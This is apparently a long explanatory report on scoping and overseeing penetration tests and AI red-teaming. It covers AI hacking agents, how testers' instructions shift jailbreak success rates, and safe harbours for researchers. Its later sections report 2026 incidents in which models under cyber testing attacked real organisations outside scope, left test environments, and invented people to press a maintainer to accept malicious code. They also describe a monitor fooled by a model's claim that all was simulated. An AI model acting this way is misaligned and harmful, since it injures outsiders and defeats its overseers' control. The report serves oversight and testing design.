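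The target was a large university's computer science network, with about 8,000 machines. The researchers paid ten professionals $2,000 each and asked them to work for at least ten hours. They also ran six existing agents and two versions of ARTEMIS, a system they had built. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model directs other models to investigate several machines at once, and another component checks their findings before submitting them. One version used OpenAI's GPT-5 throughout, while the other used supervising models from three companies and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for the detailed work. The score for each finding combined how serious the flaw was with how hard it was to find and exploit.

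| Tester | Valid findings | Share of reports that were valid | Rank of 15 | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 100% | 1 | About $60 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 9 | 82% | 2 | $59 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 6 | 55% | 7 | $18 |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | 4 | 57% | 11 | Not given |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 13 | About $60 |

Three other agents found nothing and do not appear in the table's ranking. Two refused the task, and the third got stuck at an early stage.

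According to the abstract of Lin and colleagues' paper, ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals and some versions cost $18 an hour, but the $18 version was not the one that beat nine. That one cost about as much as a professional, while the $18 version beat five and was wrong in almost half of its reports. The $60 an hour given for a professional is roughly the average American tester's salary, and a firm that hires a testing company pays more. The agents' costs also leave out the people who supervised them. A researcher watched every session, ready to stop it, and the university's staff monitored the network.

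If our retailer ran the cheaper version for ten hours every week, it would pay about $9,500 a year. The better version would cost about $31,000. Paying someone $60 an hour to watch would add another $31,000. Staff would also have to deal with false alarms. In ten hours, the cheaper version produced five and the better version produced two.

The agents and the professionals missed different things. Eight of the ten professionals took control of a Windows machine through a remote-control web page. ARTEMIS could not work well with graphical pages, so it reported minor flaws in the same product and moved on. But both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that none of the professionals could. Modern browsers refused to open the server's page, and the professionals gave up, while the agents used a command that ignored the warning.

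The professionals' results also differed a great deal. Together they found 49 different flaws, but nobody found more than 13. A client that had bought one ten-hour test from the best of them would have missed at least 36 flaws that the others found. This is a good reason to test more than once and with different testers, whether or not any of them are automated.

Ten hours is short, since most penetration tests last one or two weeks. The university's staff knew about the test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked, and there were too few participants for statistical tests. The study also used models from 2025, which their developers have since replaced with much stronger ones, so it probably understates what agents can do in late 2026.

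An agent alone would probably not satisfy a PCI assessor, because the standard still describes penetration testing as a highly manual process. A company could run agents all year and hire human testers once. This would suit a company that wants to find its weaknesses, but one that only wants to pass the assessment has little reason to buy a new list of problems every week.

### Drawing the boundary of an AI test

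An AI test also needs a boundary, but it has no equivalent of card data as an obvious place to start. Suppose our retailer adds a shopping assistant to its website. The assistant runs on another company's language model, follows the retailer's written instructions, looks up orders, reads product reviews and can issue refunds of up to $100. Testing the model alone would not show whether a customer can talk the assistant into a refund, but a test of the assistant would reveal little about how the same model behaves in another company's product.

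The card industry's rule for connected systems works well here. A component is in scope if an attacker who controlled it could make the assistant do harm. Product reviews are therefore in scope, since anyone can write one and hide an instruction in it. The retailer can also narrow the scope, as segmentation does for card systems, by removing the assistant's power to issue refunds. Testers can then leave out fraudulent refunds, once they have checked that the assistant cannot reach the refund system another way.

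Testers can attack a product as users get it, or with some of its safeguards switched off. PCI testers work without interference from active defences, and an AI developer can similarly switch off filters and account bans. Refusal training is harder to remove because it is part of the model, so testers may need a separate version that the developer has not trained to refuse. Testing with safeguards on shows what an attacker faces today, but reporting only that result hides how much the product's safety depends on its filters. Testing with safeguards off shows how much harm could follow if they failed, though on its own this result makes the product look more dangerous than it is.

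**Languages and harms.** Testing an assistant in 40 languages for ten kinds of harm, with and without safeguards, involves 800 combinations. Covering them all would take 133 hours at ten minutes each, or 4,000 hours at five hours each. Nobody will test them all, so the report has to show which ones the testers chose.

**Time.** An AISI researcher said that breaking one model's safeguards took ten minutes for one kind of request and five hours for biological requests. A tester with an hour for each kind would probably have reported that the biological safeguards held. A report that testers found no way through means very little unless it also gives the hours they spent, and published exercises have ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks.

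### How instructions steer what testers find

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) covers a part of the scope that most reports leave out, which is what the testers were told to look for. It reviews 228 exercises and methods, 38 run by people and 190 automated. The instructions differed in 13 respects, including their length, whether they named a particular harm, and whether they defined harm at all. Some just asked people to make the AI behave badly.

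The researchers then varied only the instructions. They took five sets from real exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and loss of autonomy) at three levels of detail, which gave 45 sets. For physical harm, the broadest version named only that category, the middle one named loss of life, and the narrowest asked for steps to make the poison ricin. An attacking model wrote 100 prompts from each set and improved them by trial and error against five target models, for 22,500 attacks in all. Another model judged whether each attack had worked.

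| Instructions | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|
| Broad, middling, narrow | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
| Short, medium, long | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| With examples, without | 21.7%, 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm, without | 15.1%, 18.7% |

Some differences were larger than the averages. Against GLM-5.2, the largest of the five targets, 13.9% of attacks worked when the instructions mentioned only physical harm, and 5.3% when they asked for ricin. The broad instructions let the attacker move towards requests that the model was less likely to refuse. A developer that wanted a low attack success rate could tell its testers to target ricin, then report the result under "physical harm".

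It is less clear which wording is best. Feffer and colleagues varied the kind of harm and the level of detail themselves, so those comparisons are experimental. But the examples and definitions came with the five original sets of instructions, so their apparent effect could come from other differences between the sets. A higher success rate also doesn't necessarily mean a better test, because it can come from many minor harms. Finally, the attackers were models, and people might follow instructions less literally or ignore them.

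The study concludes that the choice of instructions matters nearly as much as the choice of model. It estimates that a typical change in the kind of harm multiplies the odds of success by 1.24, and a typical change of target model by 1.31. From a starting success rate of 17%, these changes would raise the rate to about 20% and 21% respectively. But the five targets were all open-weight models, which anyone can download, and came from only two developers. In FAR.AI's tests of leading models, the cost of a universal jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold, so the choice among those models surely matters far more. The study's main patterns held when the researchers repeated the experiment with a leading commercial model, first as attacker and then as target.

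Their practical advice does not depend on the exact numbers. They treat writing the instructions as a scoping decision and want developers to publish the instructions, or at least describe them where the full text would help attackers. A test cannot show that a model is free of harms that nobody asked the testers to look for.

### Which updates should trigger a new test

A developer can replace an AI model overnight, whereas a network changes gradually. If testers examine an early version of a model and the developer then trains it further, their report describes a model that no customer will use. The retailer's supplier may also update the model behind the assistant without telling the retailer.

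The card industry's (PCI) list of significant changes applies fairly directly to an AI assistant. Significant changes should include new training, a new underlying model, a change to the assistant's instructions or filters, a new tool or source of data, a new language, and a higher limit on refunds. The publication of a new way to jailbreak the model should also trigger a test, because it makes the assistant less safe even if nobody has changed the assistant. The PCI list has no equivalent trigger, since it covers only changes that the firm or its suppliers make.

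A full test after every change would be impractical for a product that changes weekly. The retailer could rerun a fixed set of automated attacks each time and bring in testers for the larger changes. The fixed set would catch an update that reintroduced an old vulnerability. It would not find new ones, and a developer that knew the set could train its model to pass it. The retailer would still decide which changes were large, as merchants do under PCI DSS. Publishing a log of all changes since the last full test would at least let others challenge those decisions.

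### A model scope statement

A scope statement for the retailer's assistant could fit on one page:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Product | The shopping assistant on our website, with its instructions, filters, order search, product reviews and refund system |
| Version | Assistant 3.2, on the supplier's model of 1 October 2026. We tested from 12 to 23 October. |
| Safeguards | All switched on for eight days. Our own filters switched off for two. We could not remove the model's refusal training. |
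| Harms sought | Refunds to people not entitled to them, disclosure of another customer's data, and abusive replies |
| Languages | English and Spanish. The assistant also answers in about 40 others, which we did not test. |
| Effort | Two testers for ten days each (160 hours), and 50,000 automated attempts |
| Instructions | The appendix contains the full text that we gave the testers. |
| Left out | The phone version, because we have not released it. Advice on weapons, because the supplier tests for it. We have not seen its results. |
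| Who decided | We proposed the scope. The testers added product reviews, and asked for a third language, which we refused because of cost. |
| Test again if | The model, instructions, filters, tools, languages or refund limit change, or somebody publishes an attack that works on this model |
| Changes since | 9 November: the supplier updated the model. We reran the automated attacks only. |

Such a statement would make several common tricks harder. A reader could see that the tested model was no longer the one in use, and that nobody had tested it in Polish. An insurer comparing two products could see that one was tested for 160 hours and the other for an afternoon. The entry on who decided is unusual and may be the most useful, because it records the testers' objection. A retailer that wrote "all languages" after testing only two would be making a false statement, which is much easier to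 hold against it than a vague report.

The statement would not make the test good. The two testers might have spent their 160 hours badly, and the retailer would still have chosen them, paid them and refused the third language. The statement also cannot list dangers that nobody thought of. Attackers could learn from it to try Polish, though they could find that out themselves in a few minutes.

If the retailer had to publish the gaps in its testing but its competitors didn't, its candid list would look worse than a rival's claim to have "extensively red teamed" its assistant, and the retailer would probably disclose less the next year.

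## What testers are allowed to do

A client that wants an easy pass can put its whole network in scope and then use the rules of engagement to forbid the techniques that would reveal anything serious.

### What the rules of engagement contain

The rules may be part of the contract or a separate signed letter. For our retailer's yearly test, they might look like this:

| Matter | The retailer's rule |
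|---|---|
| Written authority | The head of IT authorises the test and confirms that the retailer owns the systems. Each tester carries a signed copy. |
| Techniques | Testers may exploit flaws and guess passwords. They may not knock systems offline or deceive staff. |
| Hours | Testers attack the tills only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and everything else at any time. |
| Access given | A network diagram, a desk in the office and an ordinary employee's account |
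| Other firms' systems | The cloud host has agreed to the test in writing. The payroll company has not, so testers leave its systems alone. |
| Stop conditions | Testers stop if a till fails or if they find signs of a real intruder. |
| Emergency contacts | Two named managers who know about the test, one of them on call at any hour |
| Data | Testers may show that they could read card numbers, but may not copy them. They delete their other records after 90 days. |

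Some of these rules protect people. Breaking into a computer without permission is a crime in most countries, so the signed authority protects the testers, and the limit on hours protects shoppers from tills failing on a Saturday afternoon. But rules also limit what a test can find. Sinha and colleagues point out that the rules favour certain risks, methods and skills, all of which affect the results. Many restrictions do both, so a client with a bad motive for a restriction can usually also give a legitimate reason for it.

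A ban on social engineering (deceiving staff) spares employees the embarrassment of falling for a fake e-mail. At our retailer, it would also keep testers from finding the route through the manager's laptop, which begins with a deceptive file. The retailer could protect its staff and still test that route by asking the manager to open a harmless file on purpose.

A ban on testing live systems prevents crashes, but testers then have to attack a copy that the client built from its own records, which will not include a firewall port that an engineer forgot to close. Testers would miss much less if they used a copy only for the fragile servers.

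If exploitation is banned, testers can report a weak password on one server and an outdated program on another, but they can't show whether an intruder could use both to reach the payment database. A client that imposed all three bans would learn only what an intruder might do to a network similar to its own, and the findings wouldn't account for mistakes by its staff.

### Testers who don't break in

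Many of the British testing firms that Knowles and colleagues interviewed were reluctant to exploit the flaws they found. Some stopped by default once they had confirmed that a flaw was real. One firm said it did not exploit flaws for most of its clients because they did not like it. Another wrote scenarios and judged whether an attack was feasible "on the balance of probability".

That standard can lead testers to overestimate or underestimate the risk. Suppose a route to the payment database has three steps, and the tester thinks each is 70% likely to work. Each step passes the standard, but if the steps are independent, the whole route has only a 34% chance of working (0.7<sup>3</sup>). Now suppose there are five separate routes, each with a 40% chance. A tester who judged them one at a time would dismiss them all, although there is a 92% chance that at least one works (1 − 0.6<sup>5</sup>).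 In both cases, trying the attacks would show whether the database can be reached.

Firms that did exploit flaws used only attacks they were sure about and asked the client before putting a live service at risk. Some interviewees welcomed this caution as a sign that the profession was maturing. They remembered that only five or ten years earlier, testers had launched attack programs in bulk without matching them to the target or knowing everything the programs contained.

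Other firms were more critical of the change, saying that engagements had become too short for them to check an attack program properly before using it on a client. If so, the aversion comes partly from price, because testers can safely do less when a client buys fewer days. Knowles and colleagues give few numbers. Their interviews show that the aversion was widespread in Britain around 2016, but not what share of tests it affected.

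### Cards and assumed break-ins

Haroon Meer's zero-day cards would let testers go past a flaw that they cannot exploit or are not allowed to. In the talk published by Thinkst, the client and tester first work out who might attack the client and how many zero-days that attacker could afford. The tester gets the same number of cards, five in Meer's example. Playing a card gives the tester full control of a chosen server, as if an unknown flaw had let them in. At the prices Meer quoted, five cards represent an attacker with $25,000 to $50,000 to spend.

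Meer would also hand out unlimited cards for using one captured machine to attack others. He argued that everybody knows attackers can do this, so a client should not have to pay for each tester to prove it again. If the client disputes a move, the tester can demonstrate it. Meer still wanted testers to work on real systems rather than only on paper, because they stumble on things that no diagram shows, such as a seemingly unimportant machine that holds the passwords to everything else.

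The number of cards played could also be a rough measure of the retailer's security. If testers reach the payment database with one card this year and need three next year, the retailer has probably improved, though less skilled testers might also need more cards.

One firm in the British interviews described a similar arrangement. Some of its clients did not want it to exploit a flaw, so they gave the tester a login to the server so that the firm could continue as if the attack had worked. Testers also assume that an attacker has got past the defences when they start a PCI test inside the cardholder data environment or test an AI system with its filters switched off.

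A card is harder for the client to abuse than a login because the tester can use it on whichever server looks most useful. A client that picks the starting point can pick one from which the tester can get no further. Neither method measures how hard the first break-in would have been, so a manager who dislikes the result can still object that nobody really broke in.

### Permission from someone who can give it

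Many clients rent servers or software from other companies, and a client cannot authorise an attack on a system that belongs to someone else. All the testing firms that Knowles and colleagues asked said they confirmed permission before they began, but most preferred to have the client sign a statement that it had the legal authority to approve the test. One firm said it was "too time-consuming to check it all". Only a minority insisted on hearing directly from the third party.

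Cloud companies were an exception. Testers often asked them for written permission and usually got it fairly easily, except from smaller and "non-Western" ones. But when testers first looked at a network, they often found other firms' systems that the client had not mentioned, especially mail servers, and the lack of permission to test these often delayed the work. For work abroad, most testing firms knew little about the local law and relied on the client to know it. One small firm had turned down American work because it did not know how well the law would protect it.

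Testers who rely on the client's signature can still be arrested. In September 2019, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn of the testing company Coalfire entered the Dallas County courthouse in Adel, Iowa, at night. Iowa's state court administration had hired Coalfire to test the security of its courts. The two men set off the alarm, waited for the sheriff's deputies and showed them a letter of authority. The deputies rang the contacts named in it and were satisfied. The sheriff then arrived and had both men arrested, because the county owned the courthouse and in his view the state had no right to authorise a break-in there.

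Prosecutors charged the two Coalfire testers with burglary, later reduced the charge to trespass, and dropped the case in January 2020. The court administration said it and Coalfire had understood the agreement differently. The testers sued, and in January 2026 the county agreed to pay them $600,000 to settle.

The testers had a signed letter and emergency contacts who answered the phone, and they still spent the night in jail. Asking the county for permission would probably have prevented the arrest, but it might also have spoiled part of the test, because deputies respond differently when they expect a burglar. Telling one senior county official about the test in confidence would have protected the testers without affecting the results much.

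### Duties and safe harbours in AI testing

An outsider who tests a chatbot usually has no letter of authority at all. To correct this, Sinha and colleagues list the duties that they think the organisation under test, which they call the host, and its red team owe each other:

| The host | The red team |
|---|---|
| States the scope, the attackers to imitate, and the reports or demonstrations it wants | Advises on the rules from experience, then follows them and puts the host's goals first |
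| Gives reasonable legal protection to testing in good faith | Acts in good faith and stays within the agreed limits |
| Sets a policy for disclosing flaws and allows publication after a grace period | Reports flaws in line with that policy |
| Settles who must warn others affected by a flaw, and keeps the red team informed | Gives the warnings if that is its job, and otherwise considers checking that the host has done so |

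The duties are sensible, and most would be familiar to a penetration tester. They are easiest to enforce between a developer and a firm it has hired, which is also where they are least needed. Independent researchers have no contract that could set out these duties. In 2025 Sinha and colleagues found that the usage policies of leading AI developers often gave no protection to researchers acting in good faith.

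*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asked developers for a legal commitment not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow the developer's disclosure policy, and a technical commitment not to suspend their accounts for it. Researchers risk account bans because someone testing whether a model will explain how to make a weapon sends much the same requests as someone who wants the weapon. The paper suggested that developers could let trusted outside bodies, such as universities, vet researchers in advance, or give banned researchers a fair appeal.

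*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws and rules of engagement for the researchers who look for them. It also proposes that developers run disclosure programmes that accept more than conventional security bugs, and that a shared system pass each report to every company affected. Such a system would help in cases like the data-extraction flaw that OpenAI patched and that later appeared in Google's models.

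How well a safe harbour protects researchers depends heavily on who decides what counts as good faith. If the developer decides after reading the results, a researcher with an embarrassing finding has little protection. If nobody decides, anyone caught misusing a model can claim to have been doing research. Vetting researchers in advance avoids both problems, though it favours people at well-known institutions over newcomers like the top earner at the DEF CON exercise. A developer's promise also binds only the developer, so a prosecutor or the owner of another system can still disagree that the testing was allowed, as happened in Iowa.

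Testers who have an agreement with the developer get much more generous terms. AISI, for example, can have developers' filters against cyberattacks switched off. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that it had given METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wide access to test records and staff for an initial eight weeks so that METR could investigate a series of accidents in Anthropic's own security tests. Anthropic had also set new requirements for partners that run unreleased models without those filters. Both steps came after models had attacked real organisations during tests.

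### The July 2026 test at the AI Security Institute

In July 2026, UK AISI was comparing two simulated networks that it uses to measure how well AI agents can hack. An agent had to find a protected piece of data on the network, working alone over many steps. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI did 122 runs across seven models, and in 10 of them an agent took actions against real people or organisations outside the exercise.

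AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

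AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, partly so that they could download tools, so they had not escaped from anything. The developers' cyber filters were off so that the test would show the models' full ability. AISI had not told the agents to stay off the rest of the internet or to avoid deceiving people, because such instructions had not seemed necessary for models trained to behave well. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits, but some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed.

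Two more detailed accounts followed on 23 October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms the count of nine runs and notes that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic considered the model's behaviour severe.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) is AISI's own analysis. During the incident, Mythos 5 had called the maintainer a "persona" and treated him as part of the exercise. The researchers wanted to know whether it would have stopped if it had known that he was a real person with no part in the test. They replayed the incident from just before the attack, with a simulator in place of the internet, and added evidence of this to the model's summary of its earlier work.

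The evidence changed the model's answers but not its behavior. After about four additions, when the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly, it usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. After 16 additions, it still attacked in every replay. The researchers then added a section explicitly forbidding attacks, and attacks fell to 3 in 25.

That last result is the most useful for anybody writing rules of engagement. A plain prohibition usually worked where 16 pieces of evidence had not, which suggests that AISI's missing instruction mattered. But the prohibition failed 12% of the time, and with 25 replays the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%. The researchers put the prohibition in the model's summary, where it may carry less weight than in the task's instructions. All of this took place in a simulation, and a model that suspects this may behave differently.

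Mythos 5 was the clearest case, but six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would cause real harm. The exception was Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5. Järviniemi and colleagues think it may have done better partly because it more often noticed that it might be in a test, so its good result may not carry over to real work.

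### Other tests that reached real systems

The AISI incident was one of several that companies disclosed in the summer of 2026. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that several OpenAI models, also during testing, had gained access to the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, where it eventually found four incidents. Meta then reported one as well.

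| Whose test | How the models reached real systems | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | They found a way out of the test environment | They accessed Hugging Face's infrastructure |
| Anthropic, with an outside partner | A configuration mistake left the internet connected | In four incidents, models gained access to other organisations' systems |
| Meta | A testing error gave one model internet access | It exploited a flaw at another company |
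| AISI | AISI allowed internet access on purpose | Agents targeted real people and a public software project |

Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had wrongly lumped these incidents together. In his view, they shared a lack of monitoring: "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety lab Apollo Research, called AISI's experiment "good science and reasonable practice", though he too thought that it needed monitoring built for the purpose.

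Anthropic's incidents show how a model can go wrong when nobody tells it the limits of the exercise. All four sets of instructions wrongly said that the model had no internet access, and none stated which systems were in scope. In one incident, Opus 4.7 found a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was in scope because it was reachable from the exercise. In replays with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often.

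A human tester might make the same mistake about a name, but would probably ring the client before attacking. In another incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon an exercise that had no working stop condition, found that it could not, and then broke into other organisations' systems.

### Rules for the system under test

In a 2025 paper, Sinha and colleagues included a table of duties with columns for the host and the red team, but none for the system being tested. In ordinary security that system is a server, which doesn't go beyond the test on its own. They mentioned that AI might one day have to be treated as an adversary in its own right, but judged that misaligned systems seemed to pose very little risk at the time. Within a year, models under test had attacked at least half a dozen organisations.

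An agent therefore needs its own version of the retailer's rules. Its instructions should state which systems it may touch, which techniques it may not use and when it should stop. They should also name a person to ask when it is unsure and let it end the task without succeeding. The agents in these tests had a goal but no acceptable way to fail, whereas a human tester can report that they couldn't get in and the client still pays.

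Written rules will not be enough, because an agent has no licence to lose and cannot be arrested. Anthropic recreated one of the situations as an exercise that the model could solve only by leaving the stated scope. Mythos 5 took a seriously harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that the test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. The institute is now adding finer controls on what its agents can reach, checks that each task is solvable as intended, and live monitoring that can block an action.

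Monitoring has to work while the test is running. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents. A monitor that reviewed the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the worst case, because it treated the model's claim that everything was simulated as true. A simpler precaution is to have a researcher watch every session, as Lin and colleagues did, but that becomes expensive when a single run can last 34 hours, as in Anthropic's incidents.

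These protections can limit an AI test just as a ban on exploitation limits a penetration test. AISI had given agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and a model cut off from every outside tool might look less dangerous than it is. The institute could avoid much of this problem by letting agents download tools from an approved list and blocking everything else.

Instructions can distort the result too. Telling a model to leave strangers alone barely affects a test of how well it hacks. But it undermines a test of whether the model respects limits that nobody has spelled out, because the instruction spells one out. For that test, the testers have to omit the instruction and rely on barriers alone to protect strangers.

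## Who chooses, pays and vets the tester

The scope and rules of engagement set the limits of a test, but the tester decides how hard to work within them. At our retailer, the managers who want the test passed also choose the testing firm, approve its invoice and decide whether to hire it again next year.

### What independence means under PCI DSS

Under PCI DSS, the tester may be an employee and need not be an approved assessor. But testers must be qualified and organisationally independent, which means they have no part in running the systems they test.

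So the retailer could have one of its own security analysts do the test, provided that the analyst does not manage the tills or report to the person who does. It could not use an outside firm that had installed or maintained the tills. The company that assesses the retailer's overall compliance may also do the penetration test if it had no part in installing or maintaining them, but the assessor would then be judging a colleague's work.

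The rule addresses one real conflict of interest. An administrator who set up a firewall is unlikely to look hard for mistakes in it, and may repeat in the test whatever misunderstanding caused them. But the client still chooses and pays the tester. The retailer pays the analyst's salary and decides whether to hire the outside firm again.

Suppose the outside firm makes $5,000 profit on each yearly test and usually keeps a client for five years. In the first year it finds an awkward flaw, and reporting it would raise the chance of losing the retailer by 30 percentage points. Reporting the flaw would then cost the firm $6,000 on average (30% of the $20,000 it expected to earn over the next four years), which is more than it makes on this year's test. Many testers would report it anyway, out of professional pride or fear of blame after a breach, but the rule on independence doesn't remove the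 financial incentive to leave it out.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

Nobody seems to have tested what happens when clients no longer choose and pay their penetration testers. Economists have tested this with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law requires many industrial plants to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, much as a merchant does with a penetration tester.

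Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half kept the ordinary arrangement. For the others, the researchers and the regulator changed several things:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and leave a modest profit.
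- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings soon afterwards.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the ordinary arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, but independent measurements put the share at 59%. A favourable audit was therefore nearly useless to the regulator. Of every 100 plants, 93 got a favourable report but only 41 met the limit, so a plant with a favourable report had at best a 44% chance of meeting the limit, compared with 41% for all plants.

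Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some auditors worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more honestly only under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The plants also reduced their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts.

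This is better evidence than anything in the debate about penetration testing, because plants were randomly assigned to the new arrangement. But it comes from another field, and the researchers tested the parts of the arrangement together, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed. The parts may also depend on each other. An auditor with a guaranteed fee and no client to please has little reason to lie, but also little reason to do the work unless somebody checks it.

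Checking a penetration test is harder than checking an emissions reading. A chimney's emissions have a true value, which a second engineer can measure the following week. But two competent penetration testers can find different flaws on the same network, as the ten professionals on the university network did, so a second test that finds something new does not prove the first tester was lazy. A checker could instead plant a few flaws in advance, or examine the tester's logs to see how much skilled work the tester did.

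The Gujarat plants also knew that the regulator received the auditor's report and could punish them, whereas an acquiring bank seldom sees the tester's report. If the bank picked our retailer's tester at random but still accepted any pass, the tester might report more flaws, and the assessor would have to make sure the retailer fixed them.

Random assignment also has drawbacks. A tester who returns every year already knows the network and can spend more time attacking it. A retailer with unusual till software may need one of the few people who understand it, and may reasonably object to giving a network diagram to a stranger. The bank could reduce some of these problems by letting the retailer veto one or two names, or by changing the tester every third year.

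### What testers' certificates verify

The card industry vets penetration testers less than it vets companies that run scans. To become an approved scanning vendor, a company must show its skill on the PCI Security Standards Council's test network, and must repeat the test every year. PCI DSS has no such exam for penetration testers. Knowles and colleagues explain that the only check is whether the person who assesses the client's compliance finds the tester good enough. The council's 2015 guidance suggests qualifications to look for, but the only two it named for whole companies were British.

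Testing firms can join CREST, an industry body that certifies testers and testing firms, or gain approval under the British government's CHECK scheme. Individuals can also take examinations, which vary widely in what they verify. The table shows the position in 2016.

| Credential | Who holds it | What the holder has shown |
|---|---|---|
| Certified Ethical Hacker | A person | Correct answers to multiple-choice questions |
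| Offensive Security Certified Professional | A person | The ability to break into machines in a virtual laboratory |
| CREST Registered or Certified Tester | A person | A pass in an exam aimed at people with about 6,000 or 10,000 hours of experience |
| CREST membership | A firm | Written procedures, a testing method, vetted and trained staff, and a way for clients to complain |
| CHECK Team Member or Leader | A person | An approved industry qualification and a government security clearance |
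| CHECK approval | A firm | A testing method, examples of past reports, and at least one qualified leader and one member |

Practical exams are closer to the work than multiple-choice questions, and testing firms valued them more when hiring. Still, a pass shows only that the candidate could break into machines an examiner had prepared. It doesn't show how hard the candidate will work when a client wants the test finished early or would be happy with a short report. Credentials for firms show that a firm has procedures, but a buyer has to trust that the firm follows them on each job.

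An exam is also worth less if candidates know what is in it. In August 2020, files appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub that seemed to describe the contents of CREST exams, alongside training material from a large British testing company. Critics said some candidates could have learned the solutions in advance, and CREST opened an investigation. Part of the dispute was about where legitimate preparation ends, since any firm that sends dozens of people to the same exam will learn what tends to come up. Practical exams therefore depend heavily on examiners changing the machines often, which is expensive. The leak did not show how many certified testers had seen such notes, or whether those who had were bad at their jobs.

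A few people in the British interviews complained that the industry had too much influence over how such schemes were run. Many wanted an independent body like those in medicine or law, which can withdraw a person's right to practise. This idea appealed mainly to managers, while testers feared that such a body might one day restrict who could do security research.

### Why testers resist a fixed method

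A scheme could also require every tester to follow the same method, so that a client or bank would know what a test had included. Several public methods exist. When Knowles and colleagues asked 32 people at testing firms what they used, 16 mentioned material from OWASP, a community project on web application security. Ten mentioned a manual from ISECOM, Herzog's organisation, six the Penetration Testing Execution Standard, and three the guidance from NIST. No firm followed any single one of these. The interviewees described what they used in terms such as "whatever's available" and "a combination of everybody's".

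CREST and CHECK require a firm to have a defined method and submit it for review. That method can be a blend of several, so two approved firms may test the same network in different ways. Some clients said they could not tell approved firms apart, which suggests that they learned little from a firm's approval about the testing they would get.

Studies differ somewhat on how widely testers use the public methods. *Understanding Hackers' Work* (Happe and Cito, 2023) cites a study by van den Hout, which found that testers widely used one method but ignored its advice to work in a structured way. That is consistent with the British interviews, in which firms seemed to mention methods partly to show that they knew them. Happe and Cito also interviewed twelve professionals, mostly in Central Europe, and two of them called penetration tests "catalog-based", meaning that the tester works through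 a list. So some tests are fairly standard, whatever the tester calls the method.

The testers' objections to a fixed method are partly self-interested, because a method would make it easier to catch a firm that had skipped something. But they are right that a fixed method can become outdated. One firm noted that a new version of PCI DSS had given more prominence to NIST's 2008 guidance, which the firm called "old and invalid". A tester who must complete an outdated list has less time for the attacks that intruders now use, and a lazy tester can stop at the end of the list and still appear to have done the job properly.

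Defined levels of testing would be less rigid. People working on the Penetration Testing Execution Standard planned to add them, so that a client could order a specific level and claim breach of contract if the testing firm delivered less. That would help our retailer if it wanted a thorough test. If it only wanted to pass, it would order the lowest level its assessor accepted, so the assessor's decision would matter more than the method.

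### What accreditation does for each kind of buyer

In a market for lemons, where buyers can't easily tell good tests from bad ones, a CREST certificate helps a retailer that wants a good test to rule out firms whose staff only know how to run a scanner. But a retailer that only wants to pass will look for the accredited firm that finds the fewest problems or charges the least. The certificate does little to prevent this unless the accrediting body checks firms' actual work and removes those that fall short.

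In the invented example of the market for tests, a firm saves $17,000 by selling a relabelled scan in place of a thorough test. Suppose that accreditation is worth $200,000 to the firm in future profits, and that the accrediting body rechecks one job in ten and withdraws accreditation if it finds a relabelled scan. If a recheck always exposes a relabelled scan, the firm loses $20,000 on average for each one it sells, which is more than it saves. If a recheck exposes only half of them, the average loss falls to $10,000 and cheating is profitable. Rechecking one job in five would bring the average loss back to $20,000.

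| Share of jobs rechecked | Share of relabelled scans a recheck exposes | Average loss from cheating | Gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | All | $20,000 | $17,000 |
| 1 in 10 | Half | $10,000 | $17,000 |
| 1 in 5 | Half | $20,000 | $17,000 |

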